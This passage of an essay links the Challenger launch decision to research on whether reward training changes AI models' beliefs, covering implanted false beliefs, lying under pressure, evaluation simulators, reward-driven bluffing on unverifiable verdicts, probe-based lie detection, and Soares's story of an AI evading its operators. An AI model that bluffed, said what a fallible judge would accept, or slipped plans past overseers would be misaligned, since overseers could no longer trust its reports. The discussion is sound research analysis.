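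Documents showing that people hid what they knew was a breach of the rules would count against Vaughan's account. The Commission found that Marshall should have reported the launch constraint to more senior managers, and apparently didn't. Mulloy maintained that the dispute with Thiokol broke no launch rule and was for his own level of management to settle. Vaughan attributes such failures to "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication between the layers of NASA's administration. This is a better explanation of why people at the top didn't know than of why the people on the call decided as they did.

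The cold is harder to reconcile with her account. Past success may have made erosion seem normal, but the rings were at about 31°F when Challenger launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so nobody had gradually got used to such temperatures. The engineers who had tolerated the same damage for years thought this launch was different and said so.

### Whether pressure changed what they believed

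A third reading, which combines parts of the other two, is that the managers sincerely thought the launch was safe enough, but would have thought otherwise if they hadn't needed to launch. The Commission came close to this when it wrote that managers "may have forgotten" that the shuttle was still experimental, partly because of past success and partly because of their own flattering image of the programme (UPI, 1986). Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion.

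Good evidence for this reading would be that a manager's private estimate of the risk fell under pressure to launch, without any new data. The closest case is Lund, who opposed the launch, met resistance from his main customer, and supported it within the hour. Before he changed his position, according to Mason, somebody reminded the group of tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. Those tests were a reason to worry less about erosion, but they didn't show how fast a cold ring would move.

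Lund's testimony that he didn't notice the change is what Kunda's theory would predict, but he gave it after seven people had died, when it was also his best excuse. He never said he had come to believe the launch was safe, only that he couldn't prove it was unsafe. He may have kept his original belief and answered only the question of what he could prove. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is also weak evidence of what they believed, because it served NASA's interests and nobody had a reason to give a more honest figure in private.

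The engineers' resistance also fits poorly with Bénabou's model, in which denial spreads from leaders to their staff. At Thiokol, the engineers who worked most directly on the seals kept objecting until the managers stopped listening.

Feynman found one group at NASA whose standards hadn't slipped, the people who wrote the shuttle's flight software. A separate team tried to find faults in everything they produced and treated each one as serious. This suggests that schedule pressure doesn't have to lower standards if somebody else does the checking. But software differs from rubber seals in other ways, and NASA didn't choose at random which parts of the shuttle would have independent checkers, so the checking may not explain why the software group's standards held.

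Schedule pressure wasn't randomly assigned, and the managers differed from the engineers in what they knew as well as in what they wanted. Nobody recorded what the participants privately believed before the launch. Challenger therefore illustrates well how pressure might produce a sincere error, but it can't establish that it did. If everyone on the call had written down the chance that the seal would fail, once at the start and again after Thiokol changed its recommendation, in sealed notes that neither Marshall nor Thiokol would see, the Commission could have seen whether Lund had changed his belief or only his recommendation.

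## Whether reward can change what an AI system believes

Nobody can now find out what Lund believed on the night before the Challenger launch. Researchers have a better chance of finding out what an AI model believes, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times, with and without an incentive, and examine its internal activity while it answers. But they first need to decide what it would mean for a model to believe something.

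### How developers train a language model

A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Developers first train it to predict text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that came next more probable. Over a vast amount of text, the weights come to hold a lot of information about the world, because facts such as water's boiling point help to predict how a sentence about kettles will end. The text also contains mistakes, lies and fiction, and the model learns to predict those too.

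Developers then usually train the model with rewards. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a common method in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the reward. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and supply the reward directly.

Suppose a model is asked "is this part safe?" four times. Two answers are "safe" and earn a reward of 1, and two are "unsafe" and earn 0, so the average is 0.5. A typical training algorithm makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely, so the model shifts towards "safe". The calculation uses only the answers and their scores, not any information about the part or what the model represents internally. *Truthful AI* (2021) compares this kind of training to writers learning which headlines get clicks. It adds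 that a system could learn which falsehoods score well while only dimly understanding what it means for a statement to be false.

If all four answers had been "unsafe", they would have earned the same reward, so the algorithm would not have favoured any of them. Reward can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) argues for AI agents. So reward can make a sincere error more common only if the model already makes that error sometimes.

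### What counts as a belief in a model

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it isn't under pressure to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. They first give the model a task in which a false statement would help, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat the model as having no belief if its neutral answers conflict, and as having lied if those answers agree but contradict what it said under pressure.

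Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and if anything lied more. A test that counted only false statements could not have separated these two trends.

The MASK definition works well when the pressure comes from the prompt, because researchers can remove it. Pressure from training has already changed the weights, so they can't remove it the same way. A model that has learned from reward to call every part safe may also do so under neutral questioning. By this definition, it would then believe that the parts are safe, even if it had only learned to say so.

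Two other signs help show what a model believes. One is how it represents a statement internally, which researchers usually measure with a probe. They train the probe on the model's internal activity as it processes statements known to be true or false, then apply it to the statement in question. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because the probe may be detecting something related to truth, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in ordinary text. The other sign is whether the model acts on the belief. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should set that temperature when it writes code for an oven, even if nobody has asked it about cakes.

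A model can show some of the three marks without the others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated it.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports another way in which actions failed to match statements. In one of the tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object, and before each move it lists the cups that could still hide the object. The agents often listed several cups and then guessed. Across the models and tasks, they answered on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained more than one possibility.

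When a model shows some marks of a belief but not others, it may be a mistake to insist that it either has the belief or lacks it. Researchers can help most by reporting which marks changed.

### False beliefs from training text

Training can give a model false beliefs. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum and colleagues had an AI system write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a copy of the model Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text.

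The models applied many of the claims to tasks that only indirectly involved them. One model trained on text about baking at 450°F used that figure in recipes, bakery safety advice, and estimates of oven maintenance spending. The models mostly kept the beliefs when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also kept them through four rounds of argument with another AI system, and sometimes tried to persuade it. Probes showed that the models represented plausible false claims much as they represented true ones.

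When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt, models used it but abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents also worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as the one about gravity. Kunda found a similar limit in people, who can talk themselves only into beliefs they can justify.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid training a separate model for every false claim. They put each claim in a labelled field, or tag, at the start of the prompt, followed it with a document that assumed the claim was true, and trained a small model to predict the document. They wanted the model to learn to treat any claim in the tag as part of its own knowledge.

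They then put claims the model had never seen into the prompt and measured the share of responses that acted on the claim without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the share was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after 10,000. The starting figure was low partly because the untrained model, when it went along with a claim, almost always said that the prompt had supplied it, which counted as a failure. The new claims also came from the same generator as the training claims, and when challenged, the model gave them up more readily than models trained on a single claim gave up theirs.

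Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the model was only pretending to believe the claims by translating its internal activity into words and counting words like "false" and "wrong". In the original model, a false claim in the tag produced many more of these words than an empty prompt did. In the trained model, false claims produced about as many of them as true claims did.

These beliefs came from text, not from a reward for reaching a conclusion. Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reward training, in which the model earned 1 if it acted as though the claim was true and never mentioned the tag, and 0 otherwise. The measured belief rate rose further on several tests. But they point out that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag, because the reward penalised any mention of it, including in the model's written reasoning. The internal signs of disbelief had already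 disappeared before this stage, so those signs can't show whether the reward added anything.

### Reward applied to thinking

*Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, suggests a way for reward to affect beliefs. If you visit a place full of lions and one mauls you, your brain should make you less likely to go back. But it shouldn't apply the same rule to eyesight. Recognising a lion is unpleasant, so if your brain weakened every perception that led to an unpleasant feeling, you would learn not to recognise lions and would be in more danger from them. Alexander infers that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions differently from the parts that work out what is there.

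Some thinking falls in between. Someone who suspects that he is behind on his taxes has to open a file to find out, and opening a file is an action that reward can discourage. Alexander speculates that such thinking might be about 5% open to reward. That could be enough to teach the man not to look, though not to convince him that he had paid. Reward might also affect how much weight he gives an unwelcome fact, or how readily he makes excuses. Reward is thus a proposed cause of the selective search and asymmetric scrutiny that Kunda's theory describes.

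Alexander published several objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. Some readers replied that reward doesn't favour blindness to lions, because being eaten is much worse than being frightened, so a system that learned from its total reward over time would learn to see them. On this view, beliefs go wrong when the penalty for error is slow or uncertain. The penalty for overlooking a lion comes within minutes, while the tax authorities may take years to penalise a mistake, and a mistaken political opinion may never harm the person who holds it.

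Alexander answers with a thought experiment. He owns Bitcoin that he never intends to sell, and checks the price every day. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor. He would suffer no later penalty for misreading the arrow, but he never starts to see red arrows as green. So something other than a later penalty must keep his perception accurate. He allows that it might be the way the parts of vision depend on each other, since any change big enough to turn a red arrow green would distort the rest of what he sees.

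He also separates why people deceive themselves from how. The theory that self-deception helps people persuade others explains only why, and reinforcement would explain how. Another essay, *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, doubts that persuasion explains most cases. It gives the example of a man still playing a computer game at 10 p.m. who tells himself that going to bed half an hour late won't matter, although he has nobody to persuade. The essay suggests that a short-sighted part of his mind is looking for thoughts that will get past a more far-sighted part. One commenter compares this to reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing what its developers intended. These are all informal hypotheses about the brain, and nobody quoted in either discussion tested them on motivated reasoning.

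The idea that reward can change beliefs may fit language models better than brains. A language model uses the same weights to store information and choose words, so it has no obvious equivalent of a visual cortex that reward doesn't change. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so rewarding the answer strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, good or bad.

Howe and Carroll (2025) showed in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reward can change how a model reasons. In one version of their experiment, they rewarded a small model for recommending safe options over gambles. They then gave it written principles that called for taking risks and asked it to reason its way to a recommendation. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and less, and its reasoning increasingly twisted them to support the safe option. A separate AI system scored how motivated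 the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also scored 50 of the responses, and the two scores were within a point of each other for 46 of them.

When Howe and Carroll rewarded gambles instead and gave the model cautious principles, it distorted those too. The direction of the bias followed the reward, which is good evidence that the reward caused it. But this isn't evidence of sincere false belief, because whether to gamble is partly a matter of taste, so the model could make the wrong recommendation without believing anything false. The researchers also didn't test what the model represented internally, and a model that had learned to write excuses for a choice it would make anyway would have produced the same text.

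A state inside a model is arguably a belief only if it succeeds by being true and fails by being false. *Are language models rational?* argues that training a model to be truthful could set that standard, by selecting internal states for their contribution to true answers. If so, rewarding a favoured conclusion would instead select states for producing that conclusion, which could damage the model's beliefs or make them less like beliefs. But training selects these states through the model's answers, and many different states can produce the same answer.

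### When punishing lies might favour sincere error

Suppose developers reward a model for reporting that parts are safe, and penalise it whenever a probe detects that it is lying. A model that sincerely believed its false reports would earn the reward without setting off the probe. So training might push the model towards sincere error, for much the same reason that Trivers thought evolution led people to deceive themselves.

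Being wrong also has a cost if the model has to act on its beliefs. To see how the two effects compare, suppose that every part in question is unsafe. In some tasks the model decides whether to install a part, and earns 1 for leaving it out. In the others it writes a report, and earns 1 for calling the part safe, minus the average penalty for a detected lie. Its average reward per task is then:

| | Honest and accurate | Lies in its reports | Sincerely believes the parts are safe |
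|---|---|---|---|
| 10% installation tasks, no penalty for lying | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10% installation tasks, average penalty 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 30% installation tasks, average penalty 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty for lying, the model earns more reward by lying than by being sincerely wrong, as long as it sometimes has to install a part. An average penalty of 0.2 for lying makes sincere error more rewarding if reports make up more than five-sixths of the tasks. Applying the penalty to all false reports would avoid this, because sincere errors would be penalized as much as lies. But the developers could do that only if they knew which parts were unsafe, in which case they would have little need for the reports.

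The table shows what the reward would favour, but training might produce something different. The model would have to make the sincere error by chance before reward could strengthen it. It might get there in small steps, for example by sometimes failing to look up a test result, as in Alexander's tax example. It might also find a policy better than any of the three, such as representing the parts as safe while writing reports and as unsafe while installing them, which would score 1.00 in every row. A model that did this would have no stable belief about their safety, so calling it either a liar or sincere would be misleading.

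Some evidence suggests that penalties of this kind needn't corrupt a model's representation of the truth. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe was fitted before training and its score then influenced the reward. The probe stayed largely reliable as long as the training algorithm couldn't trace that score back through the model's internal activity. If the model had generally come to believe its rewarded falsehoods, or had learned to hide its lies from the probe, the probe should have become much less reliable.

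The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has a related worry that a model could deceive people without having any thought that looks deceptive. In a story whose details he calls unlikely, an AI orders experiments from a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought about deceiving its operators. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The delays happen because the operators read the lists, but the AI can't follow that line of thought to the end. It can still use general problem-solving methods, so it translates the situation into an abstract network of points and links and searches for the quickest route. This gives it a plan to send about a dozen short requests and then the long one on a particular weekday. The plan gets past the operators, even though nothing in the network looked deceptive.

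Soares argues that if deceiving its operators would serve an AI's goal, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver tends to find such facts. In his view, developers can't train away the general methods it uses to find them without making the AI useless.

The AI in this story resembles the inspector who never examined his own rule. It also falsely believes that a long message has more than a 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. But nobody rewarded it for this belief, which it holds because its memory leaves out every occasion when the operators interrupted it. The argument is a good reason not to treat the absence of lying thoughts as proof of honesty, but a much weaker reason to expect that a model will come to believe the false things it leads others to believe.

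### Why a rewarded model might keep its accurate beliefs

Rewarding a model for saying something can change what it says without changing what it believes. The weights already contain a great deal of connected information about any familiar subject, and altering all of it would require a much bigger change than learning to give a different answer.

Experiments with other kinds of training show that statements can move a long way while internal representations barely move. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures, such as a Darwin who thinks that light travels through an invisible aether. They then used probes to see whether the false claims had moved towards the truth inside the model, on a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one. They also tested models with emergent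 misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For these models the probes measured claims about historical atrocities. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
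| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models trained on examples took on the character almost perfectly in conversation, but the probe readings hardly changed and the models seldom defended the character's false beliefs. Of the three kinds of training, character training is the closest to reward. It taught the model to prefer answers in character to answers out of character, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. These models defended false claims about as often as the misaligned models did, but their probe readings shifted less than half as much. So a model can defend a claim fairly stubbornly without representing it as true. The comparison is rough because the misaligned models faced different claims. Also, none of the three kinds of training rewarded a model for reaching a particular factual conclusion.

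Sin and colleagues rewarded their agents for gathering more evidence while several answers were still possible and for answering once only one was left. The reward did not depend on what the agents wrote about the remaining possibilities. Before training, the agents answered on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and they had listed several possibilities. After training, they did so on only 0.1% to 2.2%. Their lists, however, were not consistently more accurate than before. The reward taught them to act on their stated beliefs but did little to improve those beliefs. Because this reward favoured good evidence, the experiment doesn't show what a reward for a false conclusion would do. In *Honesty Is a Race*, a probe fixed before training could still detect the truth after reward had reduced a model's answers to a single verdict.

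A model can also learn to say something false while still being able to identify it as false. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the assistant gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and then, when asked, admitted that the answer was wrong. This is weak evidence about belief, because the researchers trained the model to make the admission as well as the error.

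The other main objection is that false beliefs make an agent perform worse. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a version of this. They showed that an agent that makes the best possible decisions however its environment changes must have learned the environment's true causal structure. For example, an agent that wrongly thought a valve controlled the pressure would fail as soon as somebody changed the valve.

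No real system makes the best decision under every possible change, though, and the proof applies only to beliefs that affect the agent's reward. If a model has to run the code it writes, its mistakes about the programming language will soon show up when the code fails. A model that recommends investments to clients may never have to invest, which would put it in the same position as the advisers whose clients bore the losses. So if reward does corrupt a model's beliefs, it is most likely to do so on subjects where nobody checks the model's claims and the model never has to act on them.

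### Rewarding true answers without getting honest ones

An obvious remedy is to reward only true answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine whether this would make a model honest. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if the model, given everything it observes, considers no other answer more probable.

For a sufficiently capable model with enough information, giving its best guess is the same as telling the truth, because its best guesses are always correct. Rewarding true answers would then also reward the model for giving its best guess. But the people asking the question can only reward true answers if they know which answers are true. They don't know this for latent facts, which are facts they can't observe.

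Suppose developers train a model to label programs as correct or faulty, and reward it for matching an engineer's verdicts. They use only programs simple enough for the engineer to judge, so every verdict is right. The model could earn full reward either by reporting whether each program is faulty or by reporting what the engineer would conclude, and nothing in the training favours one policy over the other. The developers then give the model 100 programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. A model that can detect them will label all 100 programs faulty under the first policy and all 100 correct under the second.

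Friedl and colleagues call a model with the second policy an evaluation simulator. They prove that a training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable models may produce a simulator even when all the feedback is correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. If the engineer passes every program with a certain kind of fault, for example, a model that honestly reports the fault loses reward each time, so every model that earns the maximum reward must be a simulator.

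A simulator needn't have any false beliefs about the programs. It may represent a program as faulty and still call it correct because the engineer would. In the terms used for the inspector, this is closer to indifference or lying than to sincere error. The result therefore gives some support to the view that a model rewarded by a fallible judge learns to say what the judge will accept without changing its own view of the facts.

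The support is limited because the proof assumes models that are already as capable as possible. A weaker model might be unable to represent both the fault and the engineer's failure to notice it. It might instead learn that programs of this kind are correct, much as a student learns a mistake from a textbook. That would be a sincere false belief produced by reward, but the reward would have misinformed the model rather than given it a reason to ignore the fault.

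The theorem about perfect feedback also shows only that a simulator *may* result, not how likely that is. It covers training methods that depend on the model's behaviour alone, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by using what probes find inside the model. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world in the same terms, which may not be true of very advanced systems.

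### From one model's claims to the next model's beliefs

Reward could also produce a sincere false belief indirectly, even if it never changes the beliefs of the model that receives it. Suppose a company rewards a model for praising its product, and the model learns to do so without believing the praise. People post its answers online or use them as training material, and another company trains a new model on them. The new model isn't rewarded for praising the product, but it may come to believe the praise after training on many confident examples of it.

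This is a conjecture, and the experiments with false documents support only the second step. Sutradhar and Roger had Claude models write the documents, and small models from other developers learned from them, so one model's text can certainly change what another believes. But Slocum and colleagues made the documents half of the training text, an unusually high concentration, and designed each set to present one consistent false world. On the internet, one model's praise would be a tiny share of the text about most products, and it would compete with complaints, reviews and test results. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that when claims conflict, models believe the one that appears more often or whose source seems more trustworthy. The route is therefore most plausible for obscure subjects on which AI systems write most of the available text.

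The second model's error would be sincere, and an incentive would have caused it, but the model would have had nothing to gain from it. It would be like the doctor who believes a sales pitch because she has heard only one side.

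## A model paid for verdicts that nobody can check

Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seal would fail, while nobody had to prove that it would hold. Developers can create a similar imbalance in training if they reward an AI model for one verdict without checking it, but for the other only when the model can prove it. *Honesty Is a Race*, a recent preprint by Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov, works out what a model learns from such a reward.

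Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and anyone can run the program to check. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm it, because tests can miss bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore gave their models a reward *b* for every "correct", and a reward *r* for "buggy" only if the model also supplied an input on which the program really failed. So when a program has a bug, a model is always rewarded for bluffing that it is correct, but is rewarded for honestly answering "buggy" only if it supplies an input that exposes the bug.

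Most of their experiments used logic puzzles, because they could generate as many as they liked and knew every answer. Suppose A and B are true, C follows from A and B together, and D follows from C. Then D is derivable. If D instead follows only from F, and nothing establishes F, then D is underivable. A model can prove that a statement is derivable by writing out the steps, and that it is underivable by listing everything that does follow. The researchers could have checked both verdicts, but they gave a reward of *b* for "derivable" even without a valid proof, so that this verdict would play the same role as "correct" does for programs.

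### Why training favours the bluff

On an underivable statement, a bluff earns *b* for certain. An attempt earns *r* with probability *p*, the share of attempts whose evidence passes the check, so it earns *pr* on average. An attempt always gives the right verdict, but the first model tested made a mistake in the evidence in 23% of attempts, so its *p* was 0.77.

Training favours answers that beat their group's average, and here each group has eight answers to the same puzzle. Suppose that *r* is 1 and *b* is 0.80, and that two of the eight answers are bluffs. The average reward is (2 × 0.80 + 6 × 0.77) ÷ 8 = 0.7775. A bluff is 0.0225 above this, and an attempt is on average 0.0075 below it. In general,

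push on each bluff = share of attempts in the group × (*b* − *pr*)

push on each attempt = share of bluffs in the group × (*pr* − *b*)

| Bluffs | Attempts | Average push on each bluff | Average push on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +0.0225 | −0.0075 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.0150 | −0.0150 |
| 6 | 2 | +0.0075 | −0.0225 |

If all eight answers are bluffs, or all are attempts, neither gets a push on average.

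In any one group, luck matters more than this small advantage. With two bluffs and six attempts, the average reward is 0.825 if five attempts pass the check, which puts the bluffs below average, and 0.70 if only four pass, which puts them well above it. But the advantage favours the bluff in every mixed group as long as *b* is greater than *pr*, so it adds up over many groups.

The prediction is therefore that a model will stay honest if the ratio *pr*/*b* is above 1 and end up bluffing if it is below 1. In the example the ratio is 0.77 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.96.

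### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov measured *p* before training and then trained copies of each model at different ratios. They defined honesty as the share of underivable statements or buggy programs that the model identified as such. They classed a run as having survived if honesty ended at 60% or more, and as having collapsed if it ended at 20% or less.

Four of the seven conditions used logic puzzles whose proofs were two or three levels deep. In two of these, the researchers first trained the model to give better evidence by rewarding only valid proofs of either verdict. Two more conditions used programs. In the seventh, a model answered school maths problems and scored 1 for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a negative score for a wrong answer. Answering "I don't know" guaranteed a score of zero, so a model that collapses in this condition gives that answer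 even to problems it could have worked out.

| Condition | *p* | Every run collapsed at a ratio of | Every run survived at a ratio of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-level puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | no collapses | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
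| Programs, Phi model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. This is fairly good evidence that a ratio above 1 is enough to prevent a lasting collapse in models like these. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold is exactly 1, because some of the gaps between the last two columns are wide, most of the figures in those columns come from one or two runs, and two of the models avoided a lasting collapse at ratios somewhat below 1.

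The most convincing comparison kept the payments fixed and changed the model's ability. With *r* set at 1.39 times *b*, the original model for three-level puzzles had a ratio of 0.92 and survived in none of three runs. After extra training, its ratio was 1.07 and it survived in all three. The training also made the model more confident in its answers on derivable statements, so the rise in *p* may not fully explain the result.

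In the maths condition, when the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the break-even level, the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of the problems. These included every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

Many developers also divide each push by the spread of rewards in its group, which these experiments did not do. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that doing so would lower the threshold for their first model from 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't test this prediction.

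### Why some runs recover

The prediction assumes that *p* stays at its starting value, but training with a checker can raise it. The checker rewards only valid evidence, so training strengthens whatever the model did when it got the evidence right. In the example, once *p* rises from 0.77 to above 0.80, attempts earn more reward than bluffs, and training then discourages bluffing.

But in the meantime bluffs replace some attempts, so the model gets less practice. If it stops making attempts before *p* has risen far enough, the collapse is permanent, because reward can't strengthen something the model no longer does. The race in the preprint's title is between the rise in *p* and the loss of attempts.

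To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery in some runs. It rewarded each attempt with a probability equal to the starting value of *p*, whether or not the evidence was valid. At first, the lottery gave as much reward as the checker, but it gave the model no reason to improve. A forensic psychologist who never learns whether her predictions came true is in a similar position.

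At a ratio of 0.95, attempts earn more reward than bluffs only if more than about 81% of them are valid. In all four runs with the checker, honesty fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by the end, while the share of valid attempts rose to 86–87%. In all four runs with the lottery, honesty ended at 1% or less. The models with the checker also got better at the puzzles. By the end, their attempts were valid about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about one of those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

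When the ratio is further below the threshold, the model can't improve enough to recover. At a ratio of 0.80, about 97% of attempts would have to be valid, and every run collapsed. The example's ratio of 0.96 is close to the ratios at which models recovered, so a model in that position would probably bluff for a while and then become honest again with a checker, but not with a lottery.

Bottman and Oblomkov also built a model of the race and used it to predict the results on three-level puzzles before the runs had finished. At a ratio of 0.92, the model gave each checker run a 4–13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checker runs survived, though they ended 20–47% honest, while the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less. Three runs are too few to show whether 4–13% was the right probability, but the model also correctly predicted that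 the checker runs would stay ahead of the lottery runs.

Given the race, a developer who can't keep a generous reward in place for long may do better to start with one and cut it later. The model with extra training on three-level puzzles in effect followed this schedule, and it ended 78–82% honest at reward levels that left the original model 20–47% honest.

### Paying too much for the honest verdict

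It might seem safest to make *r* as large as possible. That goes wrong because some of the programs really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, so training on them also strengthens the verdict that is a bluff elsewhere. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if

*pr*/*b* > 1 + κ

where κ measures how strongly the correct programs pull the model towards saying "correct". (Strictly, *p* here gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.) Early in training κ was close to 1 for both programming models, so they needed a ratio of about 2 to become more honest from the start. At 1.25, the Qwen model fell from 66% honest to zero before climbing back to 39%. The pull fades as the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, which is why such a run can recover.

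When the researchers trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, at the same ratio of 1.25, the early fall disappeared. After 30 steps, the model called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

A very high *r* has a similar effect even when correct programs are included. The reward reinforces "buggy" so strongly that the model starts calling working programs buggy. The researchers calculated from measurements made before training that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct.

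Unlike the bluffs, these false alarms reduced the model's reward, because calling a correct program buggy earned nothing and calling it correct would have earned *b*. The model had learned to say "buggy" where that was rewarded, and also said it where it wasn't. This looks more like biased judgment than the bluffs do, but the model may only have picked up a habit of saying "buggy". The researchers examined their models' internals only on the logic puzzles, so they can't tell which it was.

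### What a probe found in the collapsed models

Copies of the same starting model ended up honest or bluffing depending on how the researchers rewarded them. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the false verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the bluffing models believed those verdicts.

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the starting model for two-level puzzles. The probe read the model's internal activity at the end of each puzzle, before the model began its answer, and scored the statement above zero for "derivable" or below zero for "underivable". It was right about 99% of the time. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models that had been trained from that starting model.

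They used a statistic called the AUROC to measure how well the probe still separated the two kinds of statement. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen derivable statement higher than a randomly chosen underivable one. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. In the ten collapsed models, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, although these models now called almost every statement derivable.

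However, the underivable statements' scores had risen. They averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that stayed honest, but between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable statements averaged between +22 and +27. So the probe still tended to score derivable statements higher, but with its original cutoff of zero it classified 55–98% of the underivable ones as derivable.

### Whether the model's judgment moved

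Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represented whether a statement was true but had stopped reporting it. The best evidence for this is that a new probe fitted to each collapsed model classified about 98% of statements correctly, almost as many as in the starting model.

The answers also seem to have changed more than the probe's readings did. In the collapsed model with the smallest shift, the original probe still identified about 45% of the underivable statements, while the model identified none or almost none of them. One model that had only partly collapsed labelled 65% of underivable statements derivable, while the original probe classified 87% of all statements correctly.

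The other reading is that the model's judgment had partly changed. A doctor who has become too optimistic may still rank her patients correctly from sickest to healthiest while believing that all of them will recover. The AUROC would not detect this kind of error, because it measures only the ranking. If training had added 30 points to every score, the AUROC would have stayed the same, but the probe would have classified nearly every statement as derivable. If a model's belief consists partly in how it represents a statement, then it is some evidence of a changed belief when the representation of a false statement moves most of the way to where those of true statements used to be.

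The AUROC was also lowest, at 0.92 and 0.94, in the two models whose rewards most favoured the bluff. This might mean that a stronger incentive does more damage to the model's representation of the truth, but there was only one run at each of those reward settings.

A third possibility is that the probe never measured belief. The starting model answered about 99% of the underivable statements correctly, so the truth and the answer it was about to give were almost always the same. A probe fitted to it could have learned to detect either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a game in which a model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. In models trained with reward to lie to every rival, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. It ranked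 the cases almost perfectly backwards, as a probe that followed the answer would. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.

Although the collapsed models nearly always answered "derivable", the probe could have been measuring how strongly the model leaned towards that answer. If the model was 99.9% likely to call a derivable statement derivable, and 98% likely to say the same of an underivable one, a probe measuring that difference would still rank the two correctly. The rise in the scores would then show only that the model had become more likely to say "derivable".

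Jayabahu also found two reward-trained models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was. The probe fitted to conversations with allies still had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 on conversations with rivals, so it was detecting something besides the final answer. But the prompt in this game stated the number, so the probe may just be finding a copy of it. The logic puzzles are a better test in this respect, because the model has to work out whether a statement is derivable.

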